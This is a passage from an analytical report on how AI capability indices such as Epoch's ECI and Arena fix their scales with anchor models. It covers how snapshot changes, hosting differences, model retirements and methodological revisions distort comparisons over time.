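Ranking models through an anchor assumes transitivity, meaning that if model B beats the anchor and the anchor beats model A, B should also beat A. Human and machine preferences may not be transitive. A judge might prefer the anchor to A for its accuracy, B to the anchor for its clarity, and A to B for its brevity.

Two 2025 studies discussed by Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that language-model judges violate transitivity. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accepted that transitivity fails on individual prompts, but argued that it holds well enough when an evaluator averages over hundreds of them. Their own data are a reasonable test of this, because if preferences were circular on a large scale, ranking models against one opponent would give a very different order from ranking them against all opponents. With Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, 226 of the 231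 model pairs came out in the same order under both methods, and with an average anchor about 220 did. Using a single anchor therefore preserves the order of the models fairly well, but the experiment didn't test whether it preserves the sizes of the gaps between them.

An evaluator who replaces an anchor can convert the old scores using the new anchor's win rate against the old one. Suppose a model won 60% of its comparisons with the old anchor, and the new anchor won 70%. The odds are 1.5 for the model and 2.33 for the new anchor, so the model's expected odds against the new anchor are $1.5 / 2.33 = 0.64$, a win rate of 39%. This conversion is accurate only if the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes transitivity, fits the data. A safer method is to have the judge compare the model's saved answers with the new anchor's, which works even if the provider has retired the model. Without saved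 answers, win rates from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Evaluators who use an anchor as an opponent eventually have to replace it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues pointed out that "mediocre" is relative to the group, so evaluators need a stronger anchor as the models improve. o3 was too strong for their group, but it now scores nearly 20 ECI points below GPT-6 Astra and would probably be too weak for today's leading models. The experiment covered only one group of models at one time, but it suggests that a good opponent isn't necessarily a lasting reference point. The ECI and Arena avoid this problem because they use anchors only to set the numbers on the scale.

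### Changing the benchmarks

Even when an anchor only fixes the scale, the data around it still determine how far apart the models are. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one quality estimate for each model, with a method related to Epoch's, and used the estimates to work out how fast AI prices were falling for a given quality. To test the effect of the data, Zhu removed benchmarks that a check had flagged for contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into the models' training data.

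Removing the flagged benchmarks left the ranking of the models almost unchanged (0.998, where 1 is a perfect match). But it changed the spacing between the models, and the estimated rate at which prices were falling moved by 0.49 log points a year. The original estimate was 0.73 log points, or a fall of about 52% a year, so the shift would make it 21% or 70%, depending on its direction. A developer who wants to know which model is best can ignore this, but it matters to an economist estimating price declines and to anyone who uses the gap between two models as a unit of progress, because both depend on the spacing.

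Removing benchmarks can also change the order. In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to give AI scores a more familiar reference point than another model. The lab added groups of people to the fit by Ho and colleagues that underlies the ECI, treating each group as if it were a model that had taken some of the benchmarks.

With all 38 benchmarks included, average people came out as more capable than PhD-level experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI, so the fit gave them a high ability estimate. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests and scored lower. After the lab removed eight benchmarks, including the ARC-AGI puzzles, the groups ranked in the expected order, with average people at 0.55, educated people outside their own field at 1.54,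 and experts in the field at 2.54, level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The lab also ran a version that kept every benchmark but filled in some missing results, assuming that better-educated groups would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved above average people. The strange order had come largely from which groups had taken which tests, and most groups had only two to four results. The same problem can affect AI models, since developers choose which benchmarks to report.

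Ho and colleagues had used WinoGrande to fix the zero point, but it was one of the eight benchmarks that the lab removed. The lab had to use ScienceQA instead. GPT-5 was at 2.81 in the new fit, compared with 2.65 in the original. Any reference point, whether a test or a model, has to stay in the data for as long as the scale depends on it.

### The same anchors on a rebuilt index

In September 2026 the lab built its own version of the ECI. It kept Epoch's anchor scores of 130 and 150, but its scores for the leading models still differed from Epoch's. The lab used more benchmarks than Epoch but left out eight that are easy for people, and it included nine groups of people alongside the AI models. It also gave every effort setting its own entry, so Claude Fable 5 has four scores in the lab's version, while Epoch publishes one.

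Different effort settings alone can change the scale. Epoch uses each model's best results, while the rebuilt index sets 150 at GPT-5's performance on medium effort. If GPT-5 did worse on medium than at its best, the lab's anchor is weaker, and every model above it scores higher on the lab's scale without answering more questions correctly. The size of the effect depends on how much GPT-5 gains from more reasoning on those benchmarks.

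The choice of benchmarks strongly affects the scores because the data are thin. The average entry in the rebuilt index has about six scores, and only 6% of the possible combinations of entry and benchmark have a result. Adding or dropping one test can therefore change much of the data behind a particular model's score. When *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* appeared, Epoch planned to let users pick their own subset of benchmarks and see how the scores changed. It also planned to keep the anchor scores at 130 and 150 as it added new benchmarks, so two users with different subsets would see the same two anchor scores but different scores for most other models.

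The lab found that one scale was not really enough. A version with four skills (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests) was much better at predicting results left out of the fit. It also makes anchoring harder, because each skill needs its own zero point and step size. Fixing all four scales with two models would take eight numbers instead of two, and a model could be ahead of GPT-5 on one scale and behind it on another.

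Four skills also required more assumptions. With only the benchmark results, repeated runs of the same method produced different sets of skills. The lab got consistent skills only after it required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people and assumed that each new release in a model family would probably improve on the one before. Strong results can override the second assumption, but where a new model has few results, part of its apparent gain over its predecessor comes from that assumption. This is a problem for anyone using the method to measure gains between generations.

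Epoch's own method involves similar choices. Epoch published its switch to a Bayesian version of the ECI on 4 November 2026, according to the Epoch AI staff page *Alexander Barry*. Less than two weeks later, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, drew attention to how the new version handles perfect scores. On the S-shaped curve that links capability to benchmark results, only an infinitely capable model would be expected to score exactly 100%. Analysts therefore clip perfect scores, replacing them with slightly lower ones, and have to decide how much lower.

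That decision can matter a lot at the top of the scale. Using Epoch's published difficulty and slope for ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99% corresponds to an ECI of about 167, and 99.9% to about 178. The effect on a model's final score would be smaller, because the fit also uses the model's other results. But perfect scores are becoming more common, and the newest models are the ones getting them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench.

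## Reference models that were updated or withdrawn

OpenAI replaced the model behind the name "GPT-4" within months of its release, and by late October 2026 it had withdrawn both snapshots.

### Two versions of GPT-4 under one rating

For part of 2023, Arena's rating for "GPT-4" covered two snapshots. The site requested the model through OpenAI's API, which switched from the March version to the June version on 27 June, and LMSYS counted the votes for both under one name. The combined rating measured neither version alone and depended on how many votes each had received, so it would have drifted as the June version gained votes, even though neither snapshot was changing.

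LMSYS rated the two snapshots separately in December 2023, and the March version scored 1201 against 1152. With that 49-point gap, it should win about 57% of the votes between them. LMSYS suggested that visitors might really have preferred the March version, that the mix of visitors and questions might have changed after July, or that the comparison might have been unfair because the March version had never faced the models that joined after July.

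To find out, LMSYS put the March snapshot back on the site to face newer models, including the June version. It still did well after 1,000 new votes. This weakens both explanations that depend on timing, because the new votes came from current visitors and included current opponents. The June snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored slightly higher than the older one (1112 against 1106), which would be surprising if a change in visitors had lowered the scores of all later snapshots. A thousand votes spread over many opponents is a small sample, but visitors probably did prefer the older GPT-4.

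### What changed between March and June

The best-known evidence that GPT-4 had changed came from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared both snapshots' answers to the same questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | March 2023 GPT-4 | June 2023 GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (a digit puzzle) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
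| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Code that passes tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Research questions answered with a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion questions that the model agreed to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The prime-number result attracted the most attention because GPT-4's June score of 51% is about what a coin toss would give. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version gave it, averaging 638 characters, while the June version usually answered only yes or no. GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. Anyone who used the June scores to define "GPT-4 level" would have placed GPT-3.5 well above it.

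The coding result depended heavily on how the answers were graded. Chen and colleagues sent each answer to an automatic judge without editing it. The June version had begun to wrap its code in marks that format it for a chat window, and the judge rejected answers that contained them. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, against 26 for the March version. The March version's 1.2% with the search tool had a similar cause. In at least one case, it found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the software could not read.

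These models don't always give the same answer twice, so some differences between two runs are due to chance. Chen and colleagues measured this by running each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the opinion questions. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a change in behavior is not a loss of capability. It argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, a long and expensive process that developers don't repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows affects whether and how the model uses them. The article also pointed out that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. When 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime) were added, the March version called almost all of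 them prime, and the June version called almost everything composite. The March version had scored well because it usually answered "prime" and the original test contained only primes.

The current version of the paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March snapshot still scores 84%. The two findings can be reconciled. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of the composites in that range are multiples of 2, 3 or 5. A model that labeled only those multiples composite and every other number prime would score about 91%. AI as Normal Technology had left out composites with small factors. So the March version could probably check for small factors but do little more, while the June version, which answered without any working, did not do even that.

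The objection is probably right about GPT-4's underlying ability, and the coding scores support it. But "GPT-4" is still an ambiguous reference point, because claims that a model is at GPT-4's level compare benchmark scores, and a score reflects how a model behaved with one prompt and one grader. To match GPT-4 on this prime-number test, a rival needed 84% if the tester used the March snapshot and 51% if they used the June one. Both snapshots were fixed, so testers could have avoided the problem by recording which one they used.

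### Faults and hosts

Even when a tester names the exact snapshot, the results can depend on how the provider runs it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Software developers commenting on the case pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one of the bugs also affected Claude 3 Opus. That model was then a year and a half old and had a dated identifier, so a researcher could have requested the right snapshot and still received degraded answers.

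A separate set of faults in spring 2026 affected only Anthropic's own products, chiefly its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, and reversed this on 7 April after complaints. A bug introduced on 26 March kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep replies short, and removed it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

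The API was unaffected, so two people could have judged "Opus 4.6" on the same day in March and reached different conclusions, one from benchmarks run through the API and the other from daily work in Claude Code. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first, but the people who reported that the model felt worse were right.

Downloaded weights do not change, but the many companies that host open-weight models run them in different ways. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, and a composite of several tests ranged from 73.8 to 78.6.

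Much of the difference came from quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Thirteen of the services used 16-bit numbers and six used 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit services scored on average 9 points lower on AIME and 5.5 points lower on MATH-500, both mathematics tests. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems, but the drop on MATH-500 suggests the loss is real. Quick checks with MMLU-style questions showed no difference. Two hosts could therefore both claim to offer gpt-oss-120B and score equally well on a general-knowledge test, yet differ in mathematics by more than many level claims allow.

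*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between claims about a checkpoint (the exact released weights), a variant that a provider lists by name, and a whole family of models. Most price lists and results tables identify only a variant, and "GPT-4 level" usually refers to a family. Li and colleagues found that speed, context length and error handling varied between providers of hosted open-weight models in late 2025, but they did not test whether the answers were equally good.

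Arena has listed the same model separately for different hosts. In September 2025 it gave the image model Seedream 4 one entry for the version run by its developer, ByteDance, and others for versions run by the outside host fal.ai, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena has also renamed models. In March 2026 it added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's Grok Imagine image model so that the plain name could refer to the latest version. A rating quoted under the plain name in February therefore refers to the older version.

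### Claude Fable 5 before and after July 2026

On 12 July 2026, Arena changed its scores for Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards (Code, Vision, Document and Search) to count only votes cast on or after 1 July. Arena gave no reason for the change.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it could not check users' nationality quickly enough. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that screens requests before the model answers. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often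 during routine coding.

The June and July votes were therefore for two different services with the same name, which is most likely why Arena dropped the June votes. Its note did not mention the Text leaderboard, where Fable 5 also had a score, so that score may still combine votes from both periods.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured the difference on two of the company's own benchmarks. The restored model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, about 10 points below its June result. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that require finding faults in running systems, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on building tasks fell by only 2 points. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional work such as consulting, the score barely changed (43.6% in June and 43.3% in July). Fable 5 still led APEX-SWE, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

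Fable 5's June scores already included some answers from Opus 4.8. *The Batch*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, and that Artificial Analysis had counted those answers as Fable 5's. Another tester, Vals AI, published results both ways. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.2% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure, which moved it from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the same choice changed the score by only 0.2 points.

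Whether to include the fallback answers depends on what is being measured. Including them shows what customers get, while leaving those tasks out shows what the underlying model can do. The Agents' Last Exam benchmark reports both comparisons. On tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, it passed 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. With all tasks included, it passed 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

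This matters for claims such as Gordon's in July that Kimi K3 was in the class of Fable 5. By then only the restored version was on sale, but many published scores for Fable 5 dated from June. On debugging tasks, a rival could match one version and be well behind the other. Anthropic can also adjust its filters again without changing the model's name.

### When the providers withdrew them

Providers give public notice when they retire a model, so retirement dates are easier to establish than most changes to a model while it is on sale. The table lists these dates, taken from the providers' pages, for five snapshots that people have used as reference points.

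| Snapshot | Use as a reference point | Notice given | Withdrawn from the provider's own API | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Sets 130 on the ECI | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | First to overtake GPT-4 on the ECI | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | The original "GPT-4 level" | 26 September 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
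| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Set at 1000 in a study of Arena votes | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Sets 150 on the ECI | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

The distance between two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, sets the size of a point on Epoch's ECI. Epoch launched the index in October 2025, the same month Anthropic retired both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 had gone on sale that August, so both anchors were available through their makers' APIs for less than twelve weeks. Developers of benchmarks written since the retirement have not been able to test both models through those APIs.

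The dates apply only to the providers' own services. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host, and Microsoft does the same for OpenAI's models. In *Clarification on OAI Model Expiration Date*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Lu (2026) asked why two pages gave different dates for GPT-5. A moderator replied that the earlier date, 15 April 2026, was for gpt-5-chat, a separate model, and that GPT-5 would remain available until about 5 February 2027. That is eight weeks later than OpenAI's own date, though Microsoft sometimes changes its dates.

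In April 2026 OpenAI emailed developers a list of models it was about to withdraw. A user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026) pointed out that the list included the alias "gpt-4-turbo" but not the snapshot it pointed to. Developers had to guess whether OpenAI would withdraw the model itself. OpenAI's documentation later listed the alias and the snapshot together.

Providers also recommend replacements for customers to buy, but these can't substitute for the original model as a reference point for measurement. OpenAI suggested GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 in place of the March 2023 GPT-4. GPT-5 will leave the API less than nine months after that model, and OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4.1's shutdown for 14 January 2027. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic recommended Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and now recommends Sonnet 5.5.

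### How a retired anchor loses touch

LMSYS could check its three explanations for the GPT-4 gap only because OpenAI still served the March snapshot. Nobody can repeat that check through the API today. This problem develops more slowly in a composite index.

Retiring an anchor has no effect at first, because its old results stay in the data and the fit still uses them. Once someone publishes a new benchmark, however, the anchor can't be run on it. (Epoch had already met a mild form of this problem when it had to use later GPT-4 versions on three benchmarks.) A new model can still be run on the anchor's old benchmarks, but it is so much stronger that it gets nearly everything right. The only other way to link it to the anchor is through models released in between, which were run on some of the old benchmarks and some of the new ones.

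The formula behind the ECI shows how well each route works. If a score $p$ is off by a small amount $\Delta p$, the capability estimated from it is off by about

$$\Delta C \approx \frac{\Delta p}{\alpha\, p(1-p)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. Suppose the slope is 0.1, which is between the values for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, and every score is uncertain by 2 percentage points. For a model that scores 50%, this is an uncertainty of 0.8 ECI points. At 75% it is 1.1 points, and at 96.4% it is 5.8.

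In an invented example, a retired anchor scored 50% on an old test, a later model scored 75% on that test and 25% on a newer one, and the latest model scores 75% on the newer test. With a slope of 0.1, moving from 50% to 75% takes 11 ECI points. The later model is therefore 11 points above the anchor, the newer test's difficulty is 11 points above the later model, and the latest model is 11 points above that difficulty, or 33 above the anchor. If the errors in the four scores are independent, they combine to about 2.0 points. Comparing the two models directly on the old test, where the latest model should score 96.4%, would leave an uncertainty of 5.9 points.

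The indirect route is therefore better than a direct comparison on a saturated test, but unlike the direct comparison, it assumes that the model in the middle is equally capable on both tests. If that model is 3 points stronger in the newer test's subject than in the old one's, the newer test will look 3 points easier than it is, and the latest model's score will come out 3 points too low. Repeating the tests would not reveal the mistake, because every score could be accurate. Running the anchor on the newer test would give a second estimate of how hard that test is, but the anchor has been retired and can no longer be run.

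A real index uses many models to link older ones to newer ones, so one lopsided model does little harm. But averaging them does not help if they are all lopsided in the same way. For example, the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 were much better at mathematics than earlier models, and almost every model that could link 2024 to 2026 is a reasoning model. Each new generation also lengthens the chain. In the invented case, one more model and one more test would raise the uncertainty from 2.0 to about 2.5 points and add another chance of a lopsided link.

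### Models that leave a leaderboard

A leaderboard can cut the same links by dropping a model that its provider still serves. A dropped model receives no more votes, so its rating relative to newer models depends on opponents they have in common.

In 2025, researchers who examined Arena's data found that the site removed open-weight models more often than proprietary ones and showed them to visitors less often. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data on the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%, an average of less than 0.4% each. The ratings of open-weight models were probably less reliable as a result, because fewer votes mean wider margins of error and earlier removal means fewer direct comparisons with later models.

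The researchers also found that some companies tested several private versions of a model on Arena and published only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equal versions each had a rating error of about 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high on average. One name can also refer to two different models, if the version with the published rating is not the one the public gets.

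Arena disputed parts of the study. It has since changed some of its practices, though not necessarily because of the study. In September 2025, Arena began marking a score as "preliminary" if visitors had tested the model anonymously before its release, and the mark stays until enough new votes come in. It also publishes a list of withdrawn models, and its changelog recorded two removals from individual leaderboards in June 2026. Publishing removals lets outsiders check which models are missing, but it doesn't restore the lost comparisons.

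### Ways to keep a reference model usable

The simplest remedy is to pin the snapshot by requesting a fixed version by its full name and reporting that name with the result. This would have prevented the merged GPT-4 rating and most of the confusion over Chen and colleagues' findings. Pinning does not protect against service faults or new filters, and it stops working when the model is retired. It has also become harder because several recent identifiers contain no date. Anthropic used the name "claude-fable-5" both before and after the model's suspension, so testers must also record the test date.

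Researchers can still study a model's stored answers after the model is updated or withdrawn. Chen and colleagues published every prompt and response, so AI as Normal Technology could read the March version's working on the prime number questions and found that the model listed possible divisors without trying them. Researchers can also regrade stored answers. Removing the extra text from the June version's code raised its score from 10% to 70% without any new requests to OpenAI. But stored answers can't connect an old model to a new benchmark, because they cover only the questions the model was asked while it was available.

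Anyone willing to run an open-weight anchor can keep testing it on new benchmarks, which solves the retirement problem. Mixtral 8x7B, which appears to anchor one of Arena's lists, is open-weight. The gaps between hosts of gpt-oss-120B show that whoever runs such an anchor has to control how it is run. Gao and colleagues suggest a check that needs no grading. They compare the probabilities that a host's copy assigns to each next word on 1,024 fixed prompts with those from a trusted full-precision copy. On their 100-point scale, the 16-bit services averaged 99.7 and the 8-bit ones 92.1.

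Open weights don't stop an anchor from becoming obsolete, however. The error formula is symmetrical, so a model that scores 4% on a hard new benchmark is as poorly measured as one that scores 96% on an easy old one. An index that relied on open-weight anchors would still have to add stronger ones over time, though its maintainers could always run the old and new anchors on the same tests. But few readers have a sense of what Mixtral 8x7B could do, and familiarity was one of the main reasons to name a model.

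Closed models could offer much of the same benefit if their developers kept the weights and let researchers use them. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights long term and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Its page on retirements lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the drawbacks of its current practice. So far the commitment covers only storage, so it doesn't yet help an outside researcher who wants to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a benchmark from 2026. OpenAI may arrange continued access for some customers, but this would probably suit a company with a large budget better than a university lab.

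Restoring a model faithfully would take more than its weights. The effort setting, the default instructions and any filters in front of the model also affect its scores, as the faults in Claude Code and the return of Fable 5 showed. Researchers would need either the same service the public used or a clear record of how theirs differed from it.

The cheapest measure is to test an anchor on as many new benchmarks as possible before it is withdrawn. GPT-5, the ECI's upper anchor, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, have both been on sale since early September 2026, so testers have had about three months to run them on the same new benchmarks with the same settings. Doing so would directly measure the gap between the two models and make it easier to choose a successor anchor.

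## How three published indices have handled their anchors

Epoch AI, Arena and Artificial Analysis all re-estimate their scores as new results come in, so each has had to decide what should stay fixed. Epoch has kept the same two anchor models since it launched the ECI in October 2025. Artificial Analysis tied one of its ratings to the work of human experts in June 2026 and to an open-weight Chinese model three months later. Arena scored AI agents against the average of all agents on its list until November 2026, when it switched to a set of established models.

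### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's two anchor scores have stayed in place through the retirement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the switch to a Bayesian method. Other models' scores have shifted slightly between refits, as Epoch warned they might, and the causes are hard for outsiders to identify.

The gap between o3 and o3-pro shrank by more than three quarters from one of Epoch's tables to another. New estimates for the anchors can't explain this, because they would have shrunk every other gap by the same proportion, and GPT-4 is still about 21 points below o3. New results for o3 or o3-pro are a more likely cause. Epoch keeps each model's best score on every benchmark, so one better run at a higher effort setting could have narrowed the gap this much.

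A shift in the anchors could explain why Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 in early September 2026 to 166 by 23 October. If new data had brought the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 about 6% closer together, Fable 5.1 would have gained those two points without any new results of its own. GPT-6 Astra, which also rose, would have gained slightly more. But both models could also have risen by doing well on newly added benchmarks. Comparing the gap between GPT-4 and o3 in both tables would help distinguish the two explanations, because that gap would have grown by a little over a point if the anchors had moved.

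Epoch has linked the number 150 to GPT-5 at both medium and high effort, and its current explanation mentions neither setting. The anchor is most likely a composite of settings, like Epoch's other entries. If so, a single run of GPT-5 at one setting can't reproduce it. A run at only medium effort would probably score slightly below 150.

Epoch fixes the anchors only on the general index. It publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and scales them to match the general one. A mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. GPT-5's mathematics score can therefore differ from its general score of 150. The cybersecurity score uses the same scale, although Epoch calculates it partly from benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

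The leading models are now more than 16 points past the upper anchor. Epoch could move its anchors closer to them without a visible break. The conversion from raw capability $C$ to ECI points is a straight line, $a + bC$, and any two points on a line define it. Suppose Epoch had replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-6 Astra at launch and given Astra the 166 points it already had. The new step size would have been

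$$b' = \frac{166 - 150}{C_A - C_G} = \frac{b\,(C_A - C_G)}{C_A - C_G} = b$$

where $C_A$ and $C_G$ are the raw capabilities of Astra and GPT-5. No model's best estimate would have changed that day. In later refits GPT-5 and Astra would have stayed put, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been free to drift away from 130.

However, the uncertainty would move to the other end of the scale. GPT-4 would be below the lower anchor by about one and a half times the distance between the anchors. If Epoch's estimate of Astra later rose by a tenth of that distance, GPT-4's score would go up by about 2 points. That tradeoff is reasonable for people who mostly compare new models, but bad for anyone who uses the ECI to study progress since 2023.

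### Arena's text leaderboard

Arena has documented its text anchor much less fully. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company has logged every change of method since July 2025, so any earlier change to the anchor has to be inferred from the ratings. The best clue is Mixtral 8x7B's rating of 1114 with a margin of zero, which suggests that this model was the anchor. LMArena described its method when it published its ranking code, Arena-Rank, but didn't name an anchor, so it isn't clear whether Mixtral 8x7B still fixes the text scale.

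Arena's scale has moved. The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 was rated 1,201 in December 2023 and about 1,320 in March 2026, although the model could not change. Arena changed the constant, which votes it counts and how it weights them, so readers can't correct for the shift by subtracting about 120 points from every rating.

Arena changed how it counts votes several times in the summer of 2025. On 14 July it began to discard most copies of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes. It also began to discard votes from conversations in which the user had tried to make a model reveal its identity, which removed less than 4%. On 23 July it began giving more weight to pairings that had appeared less often, partly because a withdrawn model can't collect new votes and newer models would otherwise crowd it out. The weighting widened the margins of error and produced more ties.

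On 5 August, Arena corrected its vote totals to include comparisons with models it no longer displays. It explained that the ratings had always used these votes because they help show how strong the remaining models are. An anchor can therefore be removed from the leaderboard and still fix the scale, as long as Arena keeps its old votes.

The largest change to the votes came on 12 May 2026. Arena had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models since March, and it now began counting the votes from them, including those already collected. It expected vote counts to rise and scores to "shift slightly".

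The new votes differ from the old ones in several ways. The user is already in the middle of a conversation, and the requests are longer, harder and more often about programming. Arena drops any comparison that the user skips, so every remaining vote has a winner. It also found two biases. Users favored the answer on the left, and they favored a model from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, which in outline becomes

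$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_A - x_B + \beta d + \gamma s)}}$$

Here $d$ is 1 for a vote from an interrupted chat and 0 otherwise, and $s$ records whether $A$ or $B$ comes from the same company as the earlier replies. The fit estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ along with the ratings. If the left-hand model wins 53% of the time when two models are equally good, $\beta$ accounts for the extra 3 percentage points. Without $\beta$, a model that always appeared on the left in a pairing would look about 20 rating points stronger relative to its opponent than it is.

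These terms remove the biases but don't account for changes in what people ask. If an anchor is weak at long programming tasks, it loses more often when Arena adds more of them. Its rating is fixed, so the ratings of every other model rise instead. If the anchor has already been withdrawn, its strength reflects only the questions people asked while it was available.

### From the field average to a set of anchors

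Arena's leaderboard for AI agents had no anchor when it opened in June 2026. On this part of the site, models carry out whole jobs such as building an application or researching a question, using tools as they go. Arena (2026) did not ask users to compare two agents. It assigned a model at random to each session and recorded signals such as whether the user approved the result, praised it or had to correct it. A model's score on a signal was its average result minus the average across all models, with each model counting equally:

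$$\text{score}_m = \bar{y}_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \bar{y}_k$$

Here $\bar{y}_m$ is the average result of model $m$ and $M$ is the number of models. Arena then averaged the signals to get the overall score. On 13 August, the list had 49 models, with Claude Opus 5 (High) at +12.19% and GPT-5.5 (High) at +7.73% (Arena, 2026).

This method is fair to every model on a given day, but a score measured from the average falls whenever above-average models join. If 20 models averaging 10 points better than the existing 49 had joined, the average would have risen by $20 \times 10 / 69 = 2.9$ points, and GPT-5.5 (High) would have dropped from +7.73% to about +4.8% with no change in its own performance.

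On 18 November Arena began anchoring its scores to "a set of established models across leaderboard releases", according to its announcement, as reprinted in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). The aim is to keep a score from falling just because the average of the field has changed. Arena's own article on the method is marked as updated on the same date. Users can still switch to the raw scores. The announcement did not name the models or describe how Arena combines them.

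The main advantage of using a set of anchors is that an error in any one of them has less effect. If Arena holds the average of $K$ models constant, an error of 10 points in one of them moves the other models by only $10/K$ points. With nine anchors whose errors were unrelated, the typical error in the scale would be a third of what one anchor would give. The errors can be related, though. If all nine models came from the same period and were bad at some new kind of task, adding that task would raise the other models' scores, just as with a single anchor.

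Using a set of anchors also makes it easier to replace one, provided that the operator recalculates the target average. Suppose five anchors average 1200 and the strongest, at 1300, has to be removed. The other four average 1175, so the operator has to lower the target to 1175 to keep scores unchanged. Keeping it at 1200 would add 25 points to every model's score.

Four days after the change, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) at 1,487 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at 1,380. Arena derives these scores from sessions, although they look like the ratings on its text leaderboard, which come from votes between two models. A 107-point lead on the text leaderboard would mean winning about 65% of votes, but there is no reason to expect the same of a 107-point lead on the *Coding Index*. The score of 1,487 also can't be compared with the +12.19% that led the overall list in August.

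The anchor set doesn't protect scores when Arena redefines what it measures, as it had done twice in the weeks before. Until 30 September, Arena scored "steerability" by whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, and a model that made none got no credit. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge. On 12 October it replaced "bash recovery", the number of attempts an agent needed to recover from a failed command, with a measure of how often its commands fail. Arena warned that many models had shifted. In November it also dropped a signal for calls to nonexistent tools, which had saturated like an old benchmark because leading models now rarely make such calls.

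Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so that the list reflects what agents can do now. That suits a model still in use, but an anchor that its provider has withdrawn has only old sessions, so its average would be based on the jobs people gave agents months earlier.

### Three scales for GDPval-AA

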